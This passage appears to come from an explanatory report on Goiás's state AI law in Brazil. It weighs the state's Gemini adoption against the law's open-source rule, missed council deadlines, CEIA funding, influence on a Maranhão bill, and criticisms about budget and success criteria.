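Despite the preference for open source, Goiás announced in June 2026 that it would be the first Brazilian state to adopt Gemini on a large scale, for thousands of public servants (Ariadne, 2026, *Goiás será o primeiro estado do Brasil a oferecer inteligência artificial Gemini*). The agreement with Google includes staff training and a gradual increase in licences (Vera, 2026, *Governo quer centralizar atendimento em canal único de serviços no WhatsApp*). The state may have had a good technical reason, but Article 57 requires it to justify such exceptions and submit them to the council first, and no justification or council opinion on Gemini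 is publicly known. This is the clearest test of the open-source rule so far, and it suggests that the rule is weak.

Article 31 gave the council 90 days to approve its internal rules, so they were due by mid-August 2025, but Caiado did not name its members until 15 October. There are no known figures for how many projects have entered either sandbox.

In *Os planos de expansão de centro de IA em Goiás*, Gullino (2026) also reports the state's new funding for CEIA. Part of the money is for a data centre, but it is unclear whether this is the shared computing centre in Article 49, which the General Secretariat is supposed to manage. The state could have funded CEIA, bought Gemini licences or automated its lending without the law, so none of these is good evidence that the law works.

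There is better evidence that the Goiás law has influenced other states. A bill in the north-eastern state of Maranhão, Assembleia Legislativa do Maranhão's *Projeto de Lei* (2025), has a similar title and opens its list of aims in nearly the same words.

A documentary study, *Inovação tecnológica em Goiás*, judged the law's principles sound but found no specific budget, timetable or measurable criteria for success. It called for independent oversight and concrete instruments to implement the law. Article 77 supports the criticism about the budget, since it makes funding depend on what the state can afford. The criticism that the guidelines on training are unclear is less fair, because Article 55 sets out seven.

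The lack of criteria will matter in 2029, when Article 76 requires the government to hold a public hearing on whether the law has worked. One possible baseline in the study is a 2025 ranking by the Brazilian think tank Centro de Liderança Pública, which placed Goiás eighth among the states for overall competitiveness but 26th for innovation.
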